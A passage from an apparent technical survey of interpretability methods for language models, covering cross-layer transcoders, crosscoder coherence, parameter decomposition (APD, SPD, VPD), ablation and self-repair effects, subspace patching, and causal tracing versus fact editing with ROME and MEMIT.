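Replacing every MLP block with these predictions gives a "replacement model" that keeps the original attention layers. For the same kind of 18-layer model, a replacement model using a transcoder with 10 million latents produced the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also add the remaining errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed. This makes the output match the original's exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that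 the two models use the same mechanism.

The main advantage of a cross-layer transcoder is a shorter causal graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length 7 made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in layer 1 that wrote directly to the later layers. In example graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

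A short graph is easier to read, and a latent missing from one layer's dictionary is less likely to interrupt the path being traced. But the cross-layer graph presents an amplified feature as if one layer had written it once. It also hides an exchange that the separate transcoders showed, in which Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent and the two kinds then reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is unfaithful to the extent that this exchange also happens in the original model.

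The training objective can reward such shortcuts. In *Circuit Tracing*, the sparsity penalty for a latent depends on its activation times the length of all its output directions joined into one long vector. Suppose three latents in successive layers each have an activation of 1 and write a direction of length 1. Their lengths add up to 3. A single early latent that writes all three directions has a joined length of √3, or about 1.73, so it is cheaper even if the model really takes three steps. (The penalty also levels off for large values, which favours the single latent further.)

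*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true mechanism is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs, and widely used sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, and consists of cases where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders imply sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

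Interventions offer a partial check. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the version fitted to a single prompt. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably in subsequent layers. A graph may therefore identify the latents that matter but give the wrong number of steps between them.

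### How many layers a latent depends on

Researchers have usually judged how many layers a crosscoder latent spans from the lengths of its output directions. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, point out that this shows where a latent writes, not which layers determine whether it is active. They define a latent's coherence as

coherence = (sum of its dependence on each layer) / (its largest dependence on any layer)

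With eight layers, coherence ranges from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to 8, when all the layers matter equally. Suppose the dependences are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for four layers and zero for the other four. Dividing their sum, 2, by the largest, 1, gives a coherence of 2.

The definition gives two metrics, depending on how one measures dependence. Norm coherence uses the lengths ‖dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾‖. Functional coherence sets one layer's activation to zero in the crosscoder's input, leaves the others intact, and measures the relative change in the latent:

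Sᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = average of |zᵢ(all layers) − zᵢ(all layers except l)| / zᵢ(all layers)

In crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 but functional coherence averaged only about 2, meaning that the latents wrote to nearly all eight layers but depended mostly on one or two.

Demou and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn cross-layer features, but that doesn't follow from the two numbers alone. Cross-layer transcoders read from a single layer by design, and a persistent feature is available in every layer, so a latent can read it from one layer and write it to all of them. Low functional coherence is a problem only if reading from more layers would produce a better latent.

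In an improved crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the examples with high functional coherence included latents for US states and cities (6.9) and for verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" and "pleaded" (7.1). Latents with a functional coherence of 1.0 responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words. Norm coherence didn't separate the two groups, since it was between 5.5 and 7.4 for all of the examples.

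### Two changes to the crosscoder

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two features of the standard design that their fmxcoder changes. The layers have separate, unlinked weights, and nothing in the loss discourages a latent from relying on a single layer.

To link the layers, it stacks the encoder's matrices into a three-dimensional array, with an entry E(j, i, l) for coordinate j, latent i and layer l, and builds the array from a limited set of shared parts. In the simpler of two versions,

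E(j, i, l) = Σᵣ AⱼᵣBᵢᵣCₗᵣ

Each component r combines a direction in activation space (A) with a pattern over the layers (C), and Bᵢᵣ sets how much latent i uses that combination. Adjusting a shared pattern therefore changes a latent's weights in several layers at once. The version used for the main results also lets a layer's pattern act differently for different latents. The decoder has the same structure.

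To discourage reliance on one layer, the training procedure sets each layer's input activation to zero with 5% probability at every token. The crosscoder must still reconstruct all the original activations, including those set to zero. A latent that reads from only one layer is therefore sometimes inactive when the reconstruction requires it.

Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, and neither was enough alone. Raising the masking probability to 10% brought the average to about 4. This shows that masking works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the latents are better, because functional coherence measures sensitivity to the same kind of deletion that masking trains against.

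A more independent test used the best single latent for each class in six text classification tasks. The table gives average F₁ scores as percentages.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared parts | Shared parts and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

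In classification, the full fmxcoder scores 6 to 24 points higher than the standard crosscoder and also beats separate SAEs on every model. The version without masking scores highest, although its functional coherence is no higher than the standard crosscoder's. The improvement in classification seems to come from sharing weights between layers during training, and making latents depend on more layers reduces that improvement somewhat.

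Both versions also cut the squared reconstruction error by about 25–50% relative to the standard crosscoder. Their error was about the same as that of separate SAEs for the Pythia models and lower for GPT-2, but still higher for Gemma (2.03 without masking, compared with 1.58 for separate SAEs).

Finally, Demou and colleagues had a language model judge whether each latent's top activations shared a meaning or only a surface pattern. Out of 16,384 latents, the standard crosscoders had between 128 and 405 with a shared meaning, and the full fmxcoders had between 1,195 and 3,319, or 3 to 13 times as many depending on the model. The number of surface latents also rose in three of the four models, so part of the gain is that more latents had any clear pattern. They made this comparison only for the version with both changes, so it doesn't show which change was responsible. They also caution that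 the judge did not always reliably tell shared meanings from surface patterns, and that they trained each version only once per model.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition splits up a model's own weights, whereas crosscoders and transcoders learn new functions that approximate its activations or outputs. If we write all the weights as one long vector θ, we can look for component vectors P₁, …, P_C that add up to θ. Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can use neurons in any layer, and researchers don't have to choose a layer in advance.

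There are endless ways to split a vector, so the method needs some criteria. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which has three:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
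- **Simplicity:** each component uses as few layers and as few directions within each layer as possible.

Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are all necessary. Treating the entire network as one component is faithful, and minimal because every input needs only one component, but that component is far from simple. Splitting the network into individual weights gives simple components that add up to the original network, but each input needs a very large number of them.

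APD trains the components with one loss for each criterion. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. For minimality, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, keeps only the k components with the largest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The simplicity loss approximates the total rank of the matrices in those components. A matrix of rank r reads from r independent directions and writes to r independent directions.

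Braun and colleagues tested APD on a toy network with two MLP layers of 25 neurons each. The network received 100 numbers, most of them zero on any given input, and had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each. It computed each function with several neurons spread over both layers, and each neuron contributed to several functions. With only one function per neuron, the network could have computed just 50 of the 100 functions.

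APD found components that closely matched the individual functions, with neurons from both layers in the same component. A dictionary for one layer could have captured only part of each computation. But some components combined two functions, which happened more often than in a single-layer version of the network, and some functions needed several components.

### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

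APD is hard to scale because each component is as large as the whole network. It also requires choosing k in advance and relies on gradient estimates that can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-1 "subcomponents".

For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent therefore stays intact if g is 1, but may be scaled down by any amount, in any combination with others, if g is 0. A penalty pushes every g towards 0 to mark as much of the network as possible as removable.

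Ablating many pieces at once avoids the mistake we would make by ablating one unit at a time in the earlier hundred-unit sum. If SPD set g to 0 for all 100 units, the random multipliers would halve the output on average, and the loss would show that the units matter together.

SPD split the weights leading into the neurons of the two-layer toy network into one component for each of the 100 functions, again with neurons from both layers. It treated the weights leading out of the neurons as a single rank-50 component that spanned both layers. In the one-layer version, APD had divided the corresponding weights into about 100 parts, one for each function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD's result is right and that APD's came from a poorly chosen k. Two methods with the same three criteria produced different decompositions for a network with only 50 neurons, so meeting the criteria approximately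 isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

SPD also worked on a network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons in three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers. Unlike SAEs, SPD should not keep splitting a feature as its dictionary grows, because the pieces must add up to the original weights. In one test, SPD used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for a matrix of rank 2.

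SPD scales better, but it makes cross-layer mechanisms harder to find because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix. To see a mechanism that spans several layers, researchers must first group its subcomponents. This was easy in the toy networks, where the researchers knew which functions to look for.

### Decomposing a language model

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected circuit from a toy model with two attention layers that had learned to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. They also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences. With so little text, most of the weights go unused, and the decomposition can repurpose them for computations the original model doesn't perform. To discourage this, they replaced only some of the layers at a time with decomposed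 versions.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's random ablations and adds a search for the most damaging combination of ablations. If two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD should count both as important. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to discourage merging unrelated mechanisms.

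The decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) were important at a given token position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
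| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 12% |

Language models make most of their progress early in training and improve slowly afterwards, so the small difference between these losses represents a lot of training. With only the important subcomponents, the model performs as it did after about an eighth of its training. The subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant must therefore contribute something, at least in combination.

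The search for damaging ablations confirms this. After 20 steps, the ablated model's predictions differed moderately from the original's (a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions), but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust to a search this long, though they argue that complete robustness might not be desirable.

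VPD still compares well with transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting them. Some of this advantage came from the training objective, because VPD learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer. With matched objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, but its results depended less on using the same objective for training and testing.

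The clearest evidence of distributed mechanisms in this model comes from attention. VPD's subcomponents typically spanned several attention heads, and many had a recognisable role, such as attending to the previous token. This supports treating a head as an arbitrary unit, but each subcomponent's heads are all in one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents across layers, but rarely used it because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. They studied how layers work together mainly by tracing how one subcomponent influences another. The evidence that VPD can directly recover mechanisms spanning several layers still comes from the toy networks.

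### The assumption that each input needs few parts

Parameter decomposition allows a mechanism to span several neurons or attention heads and, once someone has grouped the subcomponents, several layers. It still assumes that each input needs only a small share of the components. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and say that a network without this modularity could not be divided into separate functional parts.

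A count of 205 subcomponents per position can't establish the assumption, because training directly penalises a higher number. A better test is how much of the model's behaviour those subcomponents preserve, and judging by the loss of 2.94, they miss a good deal. VPD may have failed to find some mechanisms, or the missing behaviour may come from many small contributions that don't divide into a few parts.

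The hundred-unit sum shows how small contributions could go missing. Suppose each unit comes from a separate component. An exact decomposition has to mark all 100 components as important. But if the penalty on importance is large enough, training will leave out some components, even though this adds a small error. Leaving out ten lowers the output by only 10%. The resulting explanation makes the network look more local than it is, and the difference appears only as reconstruction error.

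A decomposition can also miss redundant parts. In the network that outputs max(a, b), with a = b = 1, either unit is enough to produce the full output. A decomposition that uses as few parts as possible will mark one unit as important and the other as removable. No combination of permitted ablations can then change the output, so the decomposition passes every test even though it leaves out a backup that could produce the behaviour alone.

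## What removing or replacing a component shows

Like a sparse decomposition, the most common way of locating a function can miss a backup component. A researcher intervenes on one head, neuron or layer, measures how much the output changes, and treats the change as a measure of that component's importance. The researcher may set the activation to zero, to its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or to its value on another input (resample ablation).

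This inference is valid only under certain conditions:

- The rest of the model keeps doing what it did before, apart from losing the component's contribution.
- The replacement removes the component's information about the task and adds nothing of its own.
- A patched activation acts through a pathway that the model normally uses.
- The measured output reflects the behaviour of interest, which Lin and Liu call metric sufficiency.

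Language models often violate the first of these.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, indirect object identification, has become a standard test case because earlier researchers mapped the heads involved. Three "name mover" heads do much of the copying of the right name to the end of the sentence, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

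The effect also occurs in larger models. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate a component's direct effect, which is the amount it adds directly to a token's logit. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes any change in later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose the removed layer's output. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute substantially more. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units, so dropout can't explain the effect.

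Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between what a component adds directly to the correct token's logit and how much that logit falls when the component is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3, and the ablation measures only 40% of what the head adds. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary training text and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

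### Erasure and rescaling

Self-repair can occur without another component taking over the lost function. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. The net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They traced much of it to small sets of neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

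Attention heads can also compensate for a removed component. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed to two heads that normally make the predicted name less likely. The backup name movers work by a different mechanism.

In the neuron example, 0.3 correctly measures what happens without the head, but it is a mistake to use it as a measure of how much the head writes, which is 1.

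Neighbouring layers may often oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart mostly did not. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and developed later. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction.

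Another part of self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains grows. If D is the head's direct effect and its replacement contributes nothing, the logit changes by

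(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × D

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale thus offsets almost two fifths of the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation can distort the scale especially strongly. For one head with no attention or MLP block after it, zero ablation often raised the correct logit even though the head had been increasing it.

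### Ablations on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that much of the remaining self-repair isn't a reaction to damage either. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

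If a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then replacing a with any value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the partner statement. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and its average over the dataset is 4.4.

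| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 4.4 (mean ablation) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |
| 6 (resampled from another true statement) | +1 | −1 |
| 2 (resampled from another false statement) | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation here doubles the neuron's signal for "false" on the false statement instead of removing it, and sends the same doubled signal on the true one. Resampling either changes nothing or reverses the signal, depending on the donor. Mean ablation is nearly neutral in this example, but the dose becomes large when the two activations are close together, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data. Researchers using these methods don't choose the dose, which differs from one prompt to the next.

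Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. They had chosen directions that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Between −1 and +1, the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E = c + γλ

Here c is what the direction contributes at a neutral dose, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, called "counterweights" because they oppose the core's signal. The other 16 were "relays", which pass the signal on. For example, a counterweight in Gemma 2 9B has c = −0.33 on true statements and γ = −0.73. It contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a neutral dose and +0.40 when the core's signal is reversed. It followed the same rule at every dose, although in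 an ablation study it would appear to have started compensating.

The name-mover circuit gave similar results. A change in the core could reach ten heads. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of the seven were backup name movers, but the strongest was a copy-suppression head, with a slope of −0.89 compared with −0.13 for the next strongest.

This is good evidence that many compensating components respond gradually rather than switching on when something fails, but weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear. The fitted lines predicted responses at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, but curves fitted them considerably better, and the response levelled off at larger doses. The high share of counterweights may also reflect how Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions. They accept that some components elsewhere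 may be inactive until an ablation.

### Importance after an earlier removal

Whatever the mechanism, a component may matter only once others have gone. In the max(a, b) network, for example, removing b matters only if a is already missing. Gong and colleagues turn this into a method, conditional co-ablation. One starts with a set S of components known to matter and scores every other component u:

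score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The size of an effect is a weighted measure of how much all the logits change. The score is u's effect with S removed minus its effect with S present, so a positive score means that u became more important when S was removed. Without the subtraction, a component that is always important would look like a backup.

Testing components in pairs would not be enough. Take y = max(a, b, c), with all three units equal to 1:

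| Units removed | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| Any one | 0 |
| Any two | 0 |
| All three | 1 |

Removing one or two of the components has no effect, so the whole loss comes from a three-way interaction. If S contains a and b, removing c then causes a loss of 1, and the method detects c. If S contains only a, c scores zero. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in u's effect is exactly the sum of all the interactions between u and members of S, from pairs up to the largest group. The method needs only two ablations per candidate to measure this sum, but it can't separate the sum into its terms, and terms with opposite signs may cancel.

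A test of the method on GPT-2 small removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads, which included the eight known backups. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Some other heads still ranked above known backups, and the average precision was 0.56, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first.

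The result depended on which three heads Gong and colleagues removed. When they removed other sets of three that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. They also removed the name movers while fixing the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these couldn't compensate. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they fixed eight random heads instead. The top-ranked heads therefore do much of the compensating, whether or not each was on the original list of backups.

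There is less evidence that the method works as well elsewhere. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of circuit, its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to already know part of the circuit.

### Patching a single direction

Ablation can miss a component that matters. Patching can produce the opposite error, in which a direction appears to carry information that the model doesn't normally read from it. To patch an activation h along a direction v of length 1, one replaces only the part of h that lies along v with the corresponding part of another activation h′:

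h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. The third carries the signal. The table shows the effect of patching activations from x = 5 into a run on x = 1.

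| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit. Along this diagonal direction, the two inputs differ only because of the first unit, but the patch spreads the difference over the first and second units. It therefore sets the second unit to 2, a value that no input could produce, which activates the dormant pathway.

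Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small. To look for information about which name comes first, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has a chosen effect. The figures below show how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

| Location | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
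|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of one MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after the same layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, and patching the whole block slightly favors the correct name. This is what a dormant pathway would produce. Many such directions can exist because the block's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions and so ignores at least three quarters of the input dimensions. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks, so the researchers don't reject subspace patching in general.

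### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good explanation may include such a direction. In the toy network, they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The third unit's direction would therefore fail the test, even though everyone agrees it is the correct one.

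That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network's hidden layer affects the output. So the test can't distinguish the two directions, and the toy example doesn't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the network's hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles.

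Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP patch removed 46.7% of the correct name's lead but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a consistent shift of this size from one of them is significant. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which gave no reason to expect the direction to generalise.

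The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they also found a strong result in the residual stream (70% of answers changed as predicted) and almost nothing in the MLP block (4%). The groups disagree about what a successful patch shows. It shows that the network can respond to a direction, which may be interesting in itself. Showing that the network normally uses that direction also requires evidence such as the comparison with the whole activation, and for the MLP block that comparison is negative.

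### Reading a null result

If a single ablation leaves the output unchanged, the component wasn't necessary for that output, on those inputs and with that replacement. This is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model can do without the component under the same conditions. It doesn't show that the component contributes nothing, because several other explanations remain:

| Explanation | A further test |
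|---|---|
| Later components compensated | Repeat the ablation with their outputs fixed |
| Normalisation enlarged what was left | Keep the original scaling factor |
| The replacement preserved the signal | Use several replacement values and check the dose |
| Effects on different prompts cancelled out | Examine prompts separately |
| Many components each contribute a little | Ablate or patch them together |

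The last explanation applies to the name task. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in the relevant layer for a direction encoding which name came first, but no direction in a single head changed any answers as predicted. The two heads that earlier work had identified as most important together changed less than 20% of answers as predicted, while the output of the whole attention layer changed 48%. Testing only the twelve individual heads would have suggested that the layer didn't carry the information.

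Ablation is still useful for finding circuits despite these problems. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides the largest ones. Partial repair is more likely to affect borderline components, but complete repair can hide even an important one. Testing more components one at a time doesn't solve this. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation and gradient, and that ablating either one alone can have no effect. The only way to tell them apart is to remove something else first.

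## Where a fact is found and where it can be edited

Researchers often locate a component because they want to change what it does, for example to correct an outdated fact or delete someone's phone number. The place where a method finds a fact, the weights that store it and the weights that researchers can usefully edit may all be different, so researchers who find the weights that store a fact may still need to edit others.

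### Causal tracing on one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activation at every token and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of the subject, "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
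3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.
4. Record how much the probability of "Seattle" rises, then repeat for every token and layer to make a map.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the end of the prompt recovered much of this in late layers, as expected so close to the model's answer. Surprisingly, restoring the state at the last token of the subject also recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

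Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this with an editing method called ROME. It treats an MLP block's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" and then replaces W with

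Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it keeps the changes to other memories small.

On a test set of false facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. For similar subjects, the model still preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak of the causal traces.

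Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended model editing to many facts with MEMIT, which spreads each change over a range of layers. They used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when they used ROME to edit the facts one by one.

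### Testing whether tracing predicts editing

The success of these methods shows that, on average, middle layers are good places to edit. If edits work because they reach the stored fact, they should also work better at the layers where tracing finds that particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many had their strongest traces outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

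The tracing score for each fact and layer is the share of the probability lost to noise that restoration recovers. In the Space Needle example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.4 would score (0.4 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 43%. The score for an edit is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

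They then used linear regression to predict ROME's success:

| Information used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME leaves little variation for tracing to explain, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The high figure for choice of layer probably reflects failures at that one layer. The other editing methods give a fairer test. Hase and colleagues also used MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, on either one layer or five, and tried five editing goals. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", these were:

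| Goal | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when the subject is noisy |

Choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. The relationship was clearest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, which has the same noisy input and the same target as causal tracing. Even there, choosing one good layer for all facts worked better than using each fact's trace to choose its layer. The results were similar with another model, another dataset and other measures of success, and for facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

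Causal tracing is still useful, since it correctly identified the subject's last token as a good position for edits. But a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, because ROME succeeds at almost any layer.

### Storage, passage and control

"Where the fact is" can refer to the weights that store it, the activations it passes through, or the places where a change would alter the answer. To see how these can differ, suppose three layers in a chain pass along the subject and a number v, which starts at 0. The answer is "Seattle" if the final value of v is positive and "Paris" if it is negative.

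| Layer | What it does | Stores the fact | Restoring its output recovers "Seattle" | An edit can change this fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 1 to v if the subject is the Space Needle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Reads the subject but adds 0 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | Copies v to the answer for every subject | No | Yes | No |

If we corrupt the subject, layer 1 adds nothing and the answer is 0. Restoring the output of layer 1 or layer 3 brings back "Seattle", although layer 3 stores no information about the Space Needle. Restoring layer 2's output has no effect. Yet we can edit layer 2 to subtract 2 whenever the subject is the Space Needle, which gives 1 − 2 = −1, or "Paris".

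Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, in which an edit at one layer overrides what other layers contribute. In the chain, layer 1 still stores "Seattle" after layer 2 is edited, and undoing the edit would bring the old answer back.

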